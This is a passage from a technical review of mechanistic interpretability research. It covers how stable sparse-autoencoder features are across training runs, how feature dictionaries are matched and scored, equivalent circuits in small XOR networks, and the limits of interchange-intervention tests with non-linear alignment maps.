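Even if the individual features that tile a curve are arbitrary, the group they form may still be meaningful. Similarly, the breast cancer lists agreed better on modules than on genes. Bhalla and colleagues looked for such groups by modelling which features tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other. They recovered separate groups for temperature, colour and political bias without using any labels. Similarity between feature directions was a poor guide to these groups, because features from different parts of a curve can point in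 quite different directions.

### Larger dictionaries find different features

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and changing it changes what the features stand for. A small SAE may have one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger one may instead have separate features for base64 digits, base64 letters and ASCII text encoded in base64, which is called feature splitting. In a related effect, feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some cases it should cover because a more specific feature responds to them instead. For example, a feature for words starting with S may stay inactive on "short" if "short" has its own feature.

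*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives both from the classic SAE objective. The three vectors from earlier show the mechanism. Let a₁ stand for "dog" and a₂ for whatever distinguishes labradors from other dogs. An ordinary dog is a₁, and a labrador is a₁ + a₂ = (1, 1). A dictionary with a₁ and a₂ keeps the natural hierarchy, but each labrador adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A dictionary with a₁ and a₃ is the same size and also reconstructs the activations exactly, but each labrador adds only √2, about 1.41. The second dictionary therefore gives a lower objective, and in it the "dog" feature is inactive for labradors.

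Dorrell proves more generally that if one feature is active only when another is, as "labrador" is only when "dog" is, the pair cannot appear in an optimal dictionary unless their directions are identical. Dorrell considers the examples in which a given feature is inactive, and measures how far each feature's coefficient lies from its average, on a scale where −1 is the lowest value that the feature ever takes. In an optimal dictionary, the list of cosines between the given feature and all the features, with the signs reversed, must be a weighted average of these measurements across these examples. When "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is too, so both measurements are always −1 and the cosine between the two features must be 1.

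An SAE would therefore split or absorb a hierarchy even if the network represented it, so the absence of a general feature from the dictionary is only weak evidence that the network lacks it. The derivation assumes an ideal dictionary without the limits of an actual encoder, but real SAEs seem to satisfy the condition. Dorrell tested an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early language model, on web text like its training data. None of the 14 million pairs of sufficiently active features violated the condition. Some pairs did violate it when the same SAE processed French or German Wikipedia, or computer code. For example, a feature that marks French loan words in English text is active across much of French Wikipedia, including every time a certain grammatical feature is active. The best dictionary thus depends on the data as well as on the dictionary's size.

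With enough room in the dictionary, the training objective is lowest when every direction in which data lie, measured from a central point, has its own feature. (Activations close enough to the central point need none.) For example, if the dictionary gains a feature along (2, 1), the code for that vector needs only one coefficient of √5, or about 2.24, compared with totals of 2.41 and 3 for the two earlier codes. The same argument applies to any activation that uses two different features. A larger dictionary can always match the score of a smaller one by leaving its extra features unused, so we can't identify a correct size from the training objective alone.

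Even when a correct size exists, exceeding it weakens the guarantees. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem covers dictionaries that are too large, provided that there are enough examples. In their design for 16 true features with three active at a time, each extra column lowers the number of true features that the dictionary must contain by two. A dictionary of 17 columns must contain at least 14 of them, and one of 23 columns must contain at least two. With 24 or more columns, the theorem gives no guarantee.

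Song and colleagues observed a milder version of this effect in artificial data with 80 true features. SAEs with 160 features recovered the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between separately trained SAEs was only 0.77. When an SAE has so many spare features, several learned directions can closely match the same true feature, and different runs can learn different ones.

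## How much do extracted features change from one training run to the next?

To measure how much features change, researchers train the same SAE several times with different random seeds and compare the resulting feature dictionaries. Reported agreement ranges from 30 per cent of features shared to an average similarity of 0.80 out of 1. These are different measures, and a pair of dictionaries can score high on one and low on the other.

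### Matching two dictionaries

The features of an SAE have no fixed order, so to compare two runs we first have to pair up their features. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose one run has features a₁ and a₂, and another has b₁ and b₂. The similarity of a₁ is 0.9 to b₁ and 0.8 to b₂, while that of a₂ is 0.8 to b₁ and 0.1 to b₂. Pairing the closest two first would leave a₂ with b₂, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, for a total of 1.6.

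A simpler score, mean maximum cosine similarity, drops the one-to-one rule. It takes each feature's closest match in the other dictionary and averages the similarities. In the example, b₁ is the closest match for both a₁ and a₂, so the score would be 0.85 rather than 0.8. On real SAEs the choice of rule makes little difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two rules picked out almost the same matched features, with a Jaccard index of 0.978. The simpler rule also needs much less time and memory. The research group EleutherAI reported that one-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory for dictionaries of 131,000 features.

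Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the published version of their position paper, average over the Hungarian pairing. They call the result the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries A and A′ with d features each, it is

PW-MCC(A, A′) = (1/d) × the largest possible sum of |aᵢ · a′ⱼ| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖a′ⱼ‖),

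where the sum runs over the d pairs (i, j) of a one-to-one matching. Dividing by the lengths removes differences of scale, and the absolute value removes differences of sign. Despite the word "correlation", the score compares only the directions of the features and not when they are active.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) counts shared features instead of averaging similarities. It uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair features across training runs, once by their decoder directions and once by their encoder directions. A feature counts as shared only if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, explained in an earlier blog post that this threshold excludes more than 99 per cent of the features whose encoder and decoder pairings disagree.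 A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so shared features need not be identical. But it is far above chance, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

The average similarity between paired features and the share of pairs that pass the threshold can give very different impressions of the same dictionaries. If every pair has a similarity of 0.8, all of them pass. If 60 per cent of the pairs match perfectly and the rest have a similarity of 0.5, the average is still 0.8, but only 60 per cent pass. If every pair has a similarity of 0.69, none pass.

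The score also depends on what is compared. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports three averages for the same classic SAEs, trained on an image model: about 0.53 for the similarity of the feature directions, 0.60 for the similarity of the features' responses to 50,000 images, and 0.42 for the correlation between their codes. Pairing the features by direction or by response gave the same ranking of SAE types.

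### Shared features in Pythia and Llama

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of a feedforward network (one of the components in each layer of a language model) in Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. They differed only in their initial weights, but shared just 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. An earlier EleutherAI post reported 53 per cent for the same Pythia layer and number of features, so the exact percentages should not be relied on much.

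Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and compared all nine. On average, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 per cent chance of reappearing in each run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1 per cent, would be missing from all eight. Some features are therefore much more likely to reappear than others. The share found in only one SAE fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. This suggests some features would remain unmatched even after many more runs, though nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

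Unmatched features can still be interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the description predicted when the feature would be active. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was right 86.5 per cent of the time. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters embedded in longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have learned that the model's activations contain a recognisable pattern for these citations.

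Agreement also depended on several settings:

- **Dictionary size.** Larger dictionaries shared fewer features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found the same pattern, with matches for 91.8 per cent of features in SAEs with 512 features, 87.0 per cent with 4,096 and 54.5 per cent with 32,768. The largest SAEs also used twice as many active features, so size may not account for the whole drop.
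- **Sparsity.** Allowing more active features lowered the overlap.
- **Training time.** Longer training raised it.
- **Type of SAE.** On GPT-2, classic SAEs shared more features than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose suggest that the TopK rule makes training more sensitive to the seed because it is discontinuous: a tiny change in the input can swap one active feature for another.

Sparsity can greatly affect how many features are stable across runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 features at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70M. They called a feature stable if it had a match above 0.7 in both of the other runs. The stable share was 64 per cent with 64 active features, 56 per cent with 128 and 3 per cent with 256. At the last setting, 69 per cent of the features were never active,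 but only about 16 per cent of the rest were stable. The activations have 512 dimensions, so the uniqueness theorem from the previous section could cover at most 256 active features. Lim and colleagues did not test whether reaching this limit explains the drop.

All these experiments varied less than a full rerun would. Lim and colleagues also fed the data to every run in the same order, which they warn probably makes dictionaries easier to match. Sharing the seed is a more obvious problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They think this probably helped an earlier study match features across the layers of those models.

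### How 42 per cent and 0.80 can both be right

Song and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion, based on two experiments. One is the test on artificial data from the previous section, in which the average similarity to the true dictionary was 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for classic SAEs, which had reached 0.72 earlier in training. The similarity between runs ended at comparable values.

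In the other experiment, Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on activations from Pythia-160M, using 16,384 features, 500 million tokens and three seeds for each type. TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80, among the highest of the seven. Matched features that were more similar also tended to be closer in meaning. A language model rated how alike their descriptions were from 1 to 10, and the average rating rose from 1.7 for the least similar pairs to 8.3 for pairs with a similarity above 0.58.

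The results are easier to compare side by side. All the SAEs in the table are TopK.

| Study | Model and dictionary size | What the score measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Features that match above 0.7 in both encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | The same | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | Average similarity of paired decoder directions | 0.80 |
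| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Average chance that a decoder direction has a match above 0.7 in another run | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 | Features with such a match in both of two other runs | 64% |

The stricter test accounts for part of the gap. Song and colleagues compared two TopK SAEs and found that 83 per cent of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so at most 83 per cent could have passed a threshold of 0.7, and probably fewer if the encoders also had to agree.

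The SAEs themselves also seem to have differed. On Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found an average similarity of 0.72 for features whose encoder and decoder pairings agreed, and 0.33 for the others. The average over all features was therefore below 0.80, though it combines encoder and decoder similarity and so is not quite a PW-MCC. Song and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and chose the configuration of each SAE type with the highest PW-MCC, both of which would raise agreement. They also took activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, rather than from a single component. But Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens, which would raise agreement in their experiment.

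None of this explains why the two papers rank the types of SAE in opposite orders. The 2025 preprint by Song and colleagues obscured the conflict by attributing the 30 per cent overlap to "Standard SAEs", their name for the classic type. That overlap was actually found in TopK SAEs, the type they recommend for consistency. The published version cites the figure without naming a type.

Gerasimov and colleagues' results support Paulo and Belrose's ranking. On GPT-2, with about 60 active features, 81 per cent of the classic SAE's features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, compared with 52 per cent for TopK. The order stayed the same when they varied the similarity threshold. However, the classic SAE was less accurate, explaining 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, while TopK explained 89 per cent.

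In Song and colleagues' experiment, the classic SAEs had many rarely active features with low similarity, which pulled down their average. Gerasimov and colleagues' classic SAEs had almost no unrepeatable features, with only 0.3 per cent reappearing in 5 per cent of runs or fewer. The different rankings therefore probably come from the base model or how the SAEs were trained, not only from the scoring methods. Scoring the same SAEs both ways on both models would help settle this.

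### Which features come back

With two or three runs, it is hard to tell a feature that usually reappears from one that did so by luck. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. For each feature i in one SAE, they estimated the probability of reappearance as

p̂ᵢ = the number of other SAEs with a feature at a similarity of at least 0.7 / 95.

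The average was about 0.75, but few features were close to it. About 52 per cent reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent in 5 per cent of the runs or fewer. Gerasimov and colleagues call the first group stable and the second unstable.

Descriptions of unstable features often concerned the surface form of words, such as starting with "Tor", while descriptions of stable features more often concerned a word's role or meaning, such as being a reflexive pronoun. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions for unstable features and 11 per cent of those for stable ones. GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88 per cent accuracy from their descriptions alone.

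Some features change between runs partly because they are rarely active. Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern on Pythia, where the average similarity between runs rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent. Their experiments on artificial data suggest that this happens because a dictionary too small for all the true features devotes a disproportionate share of its learned features to the common groups. A group that was twice as frequent as another received about 2.5 times as many learned features, and the SAE recovered the more frequent group's true features more accurately.

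But frequency alone is a poor predictor of stability. Lim and colleagues tested predictors measured from a single run, scoring each by the chance that it ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one. Guessing would score 0.5. Frequency scored 0.61, a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary scored 0.82, and six measurements together scored 0.87. Features in crowded regions were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated directions to be the ones that every run has to find.

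Two checks count against the possibility that crowded features match only by accident because they have more neighbours. Randomly rotating the other dictionary, which preserves its internal angles but destroys any correspondence, left no matches above 0.7. Matched features were also active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost no correlation. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models as predictors fitted on those models' own data. It could therefore save researchers from training several SAEs for every new model, at least within one family.

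### What removing the unstable features does

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much stable and unstable features matter by removing each kind from the codes in separate tests. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable features' lower frequency. This more than compensates on average, because four unstable features have a combined frequency of 4 × 0.18 = 0.72, compared with 0.44 for one stable feature. Removing the unstable features still reduced the explained variance only slightly, while removing a quarter as many stable features reduced it much more. The effect on GPT-2's next-token predictions followed the same pattern.

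This is reassuring for someone who wants a summary of the typical activation. It is less informative about rare inputs, because these measurements average over all tokens, and a feature that matters a lot on one token in 100,000 would barely affect them.

As a group, the unstable features effectively occupied about 59 to 65 per cent of the dimensions of the full space, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. The main directions of the region they occupied in one run also described the unstable features of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often produce different axes for the same region, much as any pair of perpendicular axes can describe the circle of weekdays.

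Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in almost every run. The mechanism can therefore produce unstable features, but they acknowledge that it is less certain whether it explains most of the unstable features in GPT-2. The shared region is large, and even a randomly chosen region with 60 per cent of the dimensions would capture about 60 per cent of the variance of evenly spread directions, so some overlap between runs is inevitable.

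### Agreement compared with chance

Similarity scores need a baseline for the same reason. Two random dictionaries score above zero because each feature is compared with thousands of candidates and only its best match counts. This baseline rises with the number of features and falls with the number of dimensions, so a score well above chance in one setting can be no better than chance in another.

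*Sparse Autoencoders as Implicit Diversification Regularisers for Cross-Sectional Cryptocurrency Returns* (2026) found that SAEs trained with different seeds had an average matched similarity of 0.13, compared with 0.117 for random dictionaries of the same shape. The agreement was not due to chance, since all 50 pairs of SAEs scored higher than the best of 500 random draws. But the best of 3,200 matches scored only 0.23, and each seed had in effect learned its own dictionary. The benefit to the investment portfolio was nevertheless the same for every seed.

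Comparisons with random dictionaries also show that dictionaries become repeatable much later than they become accurate. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small network that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the dictionaries were then no more alike than random ones. Their mean maximum similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random baseline of about 0.30.

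The similarity score can also rise for the wrong reason. When Liu reset inactive features during training, a common way to put them back to use, the score jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below that of SAEs trained without resets. Stopping at epoch 10 would have given the misleading impression that agreement was excellent.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same delay. After short training, the reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between dictionaries from different runs was still within 1.5 per cent of the random baseline. Longer training brought the feature directions into agreement, but agreement on when the features were active and on their effects lagged behind.

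The amount of data has a similar effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with others trained on 500 million tokens. By 25 to 50 million tokens, the reconstruction was generally very close to that of the full SAE. The share of features that passed Paulo and Belrose's test rose much more slowly:

| Tokens | BatchTopK SAE | Classic SAE |
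|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a variant that limits the number of active features over a batch of inputs instead of on each one. These comparisons may make the smaller samples look better than they should, because the runs may have started from the same initial weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the initial weights were different.

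A likely reason for the delay is that many dictionaries reconstruct the activations almost equally well. Once an SAE has reached one of them, the loss only weakly favours any particular one. More training does not seem to remove the variation between runs entirely. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

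Random baselines are useful for other scores too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and did about as well when researchers used the features to edit the model's behaviour. Repeatability is better at exposing some of these failures. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained version of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly, but few of the features reappeared across seeds.

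### Pooling features from several runs

If some features reappear in nearly every run, researchers can collect them into one dictionary. Gadgil, Lin and Lee had earlier proposed combining SAEs with different seeds, in the simplest version by putting all their features side by side. That makes the dictionary several times larger and fills it with near-duplicates. Gerasimov and colleagues instead keep the dictionary at its original size, in four steps:

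1. Train several SAEs with different seeds.
2. Pool their features, and skip any with a similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool.
3. Estimate how often each pooled feature reappears, and keep the 16,384 most repeatable.
4. Use these to start a new SAE, and train it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

The pooled SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. Four source SAEs were enough to fill most of the dictionary with repeatable features. On standard tests, the pooled SAE did slightly better at representing a known concept with a single feature (0.673 against 0.656) and at having features that a language model could describe (0.850 against 0.818). It did slightly worse on two tests that remove features to change a specific behaviour. An SAE built from the least repeatable features performed worse than one given the same brief training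 from random weights.

The method therefore improved stability with little loss of accuracy in this setting, but it requires several complete training runs, which Barez and colleagues list as the main drawback of combining seeds. The final training step also undid some of the gain in stability, because some features drifted towards directions that reappear less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

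Selecting for repeatability also favours common features. Song and colleagues warn that features for minority groups, low-resource languages or infrequent behaviours may be less consistent across runs, so researchers who rely on consistency could overlook them. Someone searching for a rare but dangerous behaviour might therefore do better to keep the features from every run, including those that appeared in only one.

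## Can one behaviour have several circuits and several algorithms?

A dictionary of features lists what a network may represent, but to explain a behaviour, researchers also need to know how the network gets from its inputs to its output. Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies. "Where-then-what" starts with a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out which algorithm the circuit carries out. "What-then-where" starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network for places that hold its intermediate values.

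They tested both strategies on small multilayer perceptrons (plain networks of neurons arranged in layers) that had learned Boolean functions, which turn zeros and ones into a single zero or one. Besides the rival perfect circuits already mentioned, they found that one circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm fitted it in more than one place.

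### Six perfect circuits for XOR

XOR is the Boolean function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A hand-built network with four hidden neurons is enough to show how the ambiguity arises. Each neuron is either active (1) or inactive (0):

| Neuron | Active when | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | at least one input is 1 | +1 |
| h₂ | both inputs are 1 | −1 |
| h₃ | only the first input is 1 | +1 |
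| h₄ | only the second input is 1 | +1 |

The network outputs 1 if h₁ − h₂ + h₃ + h₄ is above 0.5. The sum is 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 2 for the other two, so the network computes XOR.

To score a circuit, we set every neuron outside it to 0 and compare the outputs:

circuit error = the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree.

There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to keep or delete the hidden neurons, and six of them have a circuit error of 0. Four of the six contain a neuron that could be deleted without raising the error. The other two are {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}, which have no neuron in common and use different algorithms. One computes "at least one, but not both", and the other computes "only the first, or only the second". Choosing the smallest circuit does not settle which to use, because both have two neurons.

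Each circuit also has several interpretations. In {h₁, h₂}, h₂ is never active while h₁ is inactive, so the output neuron could be computing "h₁ and not h₂" or "h₁ XOR h₂". An analyst can also treat an active hidden neuron as a 1 or as a 0, so that h₂ stands for "both" or for "not both". With two labellings for each hidden neuron and two possible output gates, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 interpretations. Changing the labels is harmless, like flipping the sign of a feature direction, but the two gates give different outputs when h₂ is on and h₁ is off, which no ordinary input produces. If we force the neurons into that state, the circuit outputs 0, which matches "h₁ and not h₂", whereas "h₁ XOR h₂" would give 1.

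The number of candidates grows quickly if we can delete individual connections as well. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output has 18 connections, so it has 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible circuits. Each additional connection doubles that number, which limits exhaustive searches to tiny networks.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) examines when equivalent circuits arise, again in small perceptrons trained on Boolean tasks. Widening the hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits. Some increase is expected from counting alone, because adding an idle fifth neuron to the XOR network would double the perfect circuits from six to twelve without producing a new algorithm. Task complexity was also a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway, with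 increasingly redundant circuits. Methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large language model, but researchers can search for alternatives to the ones they already have. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) did this on many common benchmarks and found circuits that performed well but shared very little structure. This held for the major circuit discovery methods. One circuit had only three edges, none of which was individually indispensable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that superposition naturally produces such alternatives. Performing well is a weaker standard than having a circuit error of 0, so these circuits are better described as nearly equivalent than as exactly tied.

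### Trying to break the tie

Comparing circuits on more inputs does not always show which one best matches the full network. In *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, a post in a series of blog experiments on a tiny XOR network, the two leading candidates, numbered 34 and 44, matched the full network equally well on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the usual range.

The experimenters then changed the activations of individual neurons. For neurons inside a circuit, they made the same change in the circuit and in the full network and compared the effects. With activations in their normal range, circuit 34 matched the full network slightly more closely than circuit 44 did. With extreme activations, most circuits passed this test, probably because the neurons' response flattens out at such values and hides any differences.

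If a circuit explains a behaviour, changing neurons outside the circuit should have little effect on that behaviour. The candidate circuits passed this test with normal activations, but all of them failed it with extreme ones. Circuit 34 had the better average over the four tests, though the experimenters thought the difference was too small to decide between the circuits. The results come from one toy network, and the extreme activations may be irrelevant to how it normally works.

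The hand-built network has a similar problem even with normal activations. The circuit {h₃, h₄} makes no errors when we delete h₁ and h₂ together. But if we delete only h₂, the sum for the input (1, 1) rises from 0 to 1 and the network gives the wrong answer. A neuron outside a perfect circuit can therefore be essential to the full network. Deleting h₁ and h₂ together does not reveal this, because they cancel each other on that input.

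### Swapping values between two runs

The what-then-where strategy needs a way to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The usual test is an interchange intervention, which has three steps:

1. Run the algorithm and the network on a "source" input. Record one of the algorithm's intermediate values and the activations that are supposed to encode it.
2. Run both on a different "base" input, but overwrite the intermediate value and the activations with the recorded ones.
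3. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tests in which a network and an algorithm give the same output after activations in the network and the corresponding intermediate value in the algorithm are replaced with their values from another input. A high score is evidence that the activations play the same part in the network as the intermediate value plays in the algorithm.

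For example, suppose that h₂ encodes the intermediate value "both" in the algorithm "at least one, but not both". With (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the swap changes the algorithm's output from 1 to 0. In the full network, it only lowers the sum from 2 to 1, and the output stays 1 because h₃ is still active. The algorithm and the network disagree on two of the 16 pairs of base and source, which gives an IIA of 87.5 per cent. The rival algorithm, tested by swapping "only the first" in h₃, fails on three pairs and scores about 81 per cent. Neither algorithm fully describes the network, because the network does both calculations and adds the results.

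A perfect score doesn't mean the algorithm is unique either. If we remove h₃ and h₄, "at least one, but not both" has an IIA of 100 per cent in what remains. So does a different algorithm, which counts the inputs that are 1 and outputs 1 if the count is exactly one. Together, h₁ and h₂ encode the count. Both are inactive when it is zero, only h₁ is active when it is one, and both are active when it is two.

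### Any algorithm fits if the map is unrestricted

A variable need not be encoded in whole neurons, so researchers often use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new variables. They swap some of these variables between runs and convert the result back into activations with φ⁻¹. Distributed alignment search trains φ so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's after the swaps. The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation of the axes.

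Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with every network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
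- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the correct output on every input.

The proof is easiest to follow with XOR. The algorithm copies the first input into a variable v, then outputs v XOR the second input. Suppose φ maps a hidden layer to two new variables, a slot for v and a spare. For each of the four input pairs, φ writes a unique code number into both slots. The code in v's slot then determines the value of v, even if the network never uses the first input separately.

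An interchange intervention takes the code for v from the source and the spare code from the base. Of the 16 possible combinations, four have the same source and base, and these correspond to activations that the network produces normally. The other 12 never occur without an intervention, so the network's normal behaviour doesn't constrain them. For each of these 12, we work out which output the algorithm requires and let φ⁻¹ return some unused activations that lead the rest of the network to that output. The third assumption ensures that such activations exist, so every swap gives the output the algorithm requires.

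The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Unused activations always remain, because the combinations are countable while the activations that lead to any given output are uncountable.

The 12 answers in the example come from the algorithm, and φ only stores them. If φ is unrestricted, a perfect IIA is therefore no evidence of how the network computes XOR. Sutter and colleagues call the construction an extreme form of overfitting, since it requires complete knowledge of both the network and the algorithm. The theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

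### Perfect alignment with untrained networks

To test whether such maps can be learned in practice, the researchers trained linear maps and non-linear maps built from invertible neural networks. One task was hierarchical equality, in which the model receives four vectors and must decide whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value.

With linear maps, algorithms that compute one or both of these equalities as intermediate steps had a much lower IIA in the third layer of a trained network than in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the IIA was almost perfect in every layer, so the linear result is not enough to conclude that the network holds the equalities mainly in its early layers. The IIA with non-linear maps exceeded 80 per cent even for an untrained network with random weights.

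One algorithm, which copies the first vector and then computes the answer in a single step, had an IIA of around 50 per cent with every map. Further experiments suggested that the vector could be recovered from the activations, but that the non-linear map was too small to learn the alignment. So an alignment can exist and still be hard to learn. The theorem also does not strictly apply to this task, because the vectors contain continuous numbers, which makes the set of possible inputs uncountable.

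The other main task was indirect object identification, such as completing "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bag to" with "Anna". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. The researchers tested four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest had learned the task. Non-linear maps could align the algorithm with all four models, although less accurately with the two smallest. They also reached an IIA of 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of all four sizes.

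These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. The largest model only began to do the task around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer non-linear map had almost perfect IIA throughout training. The IIA of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

The non-linear maps generalised to new sentences in the main experiments, but they failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training data. A researcher who reports a high IIA can therefore repeat the analysis with new names and on an untrained network. If the score falls sharply with new names, or stays high on the untrained network, the algorithm may have come from the map rather than the network.

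### Why linearity is an extra assumption

A linear map can't carry out the construction in the proof. In a layer of 16 neurons, for example, a rotation has only 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 adjustable numbers, so it cannot send arbitrary combinations to arbitrary activations. Restricting φ to linear maps therefore prevents the trivial result.

But the definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, does not require linearity. The restriction comes from the linear representation hypothesis, a separate claim that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence of exceptions, including a finding that language models arrange numbers along a helix. If a network encodes a variable non-linearly, a linear search may miss it, so a low IIA does not show that the variable is absent. A more flexible map might find the variable, but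 it might also find variables that the network doesn't use.

The linear map's IIA closely matches the model's learning curve, which makes the linear hypothesis look attractive here. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself. Researchers faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity in an earlier debate about probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from activations, and never resolved it. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case whether a linear map is appropriate.

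### When do two models share an interpretation?

If one circuit can have many interpretations and one interpretation can have many circuits, comparing individual circuits or interpretations is not very informative. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva instead compare the sets of models that implement each interpretation. They call two interpretations equivalent if the same models implement both, and approximately equivalent if every implementation of either one is less than ε away from the nearest implementation of the other.

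They also propose a test, called Congruity, that doesn't require anyone to know the interpretations. It creates variants of each model by changing components that do not matter for the behaviour, so that the variants should share the model's interpretation. It then checks whether each model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Similarity here means how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. If a model is closer to its own variant in a share p of the comparisons, the score is

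1 − |2p − 1|.

If the two models share an interpretation, the model's own variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If it is always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of one sorting and one counting network scored only 0.01. The score therefore reflected how much the algorithms differed.

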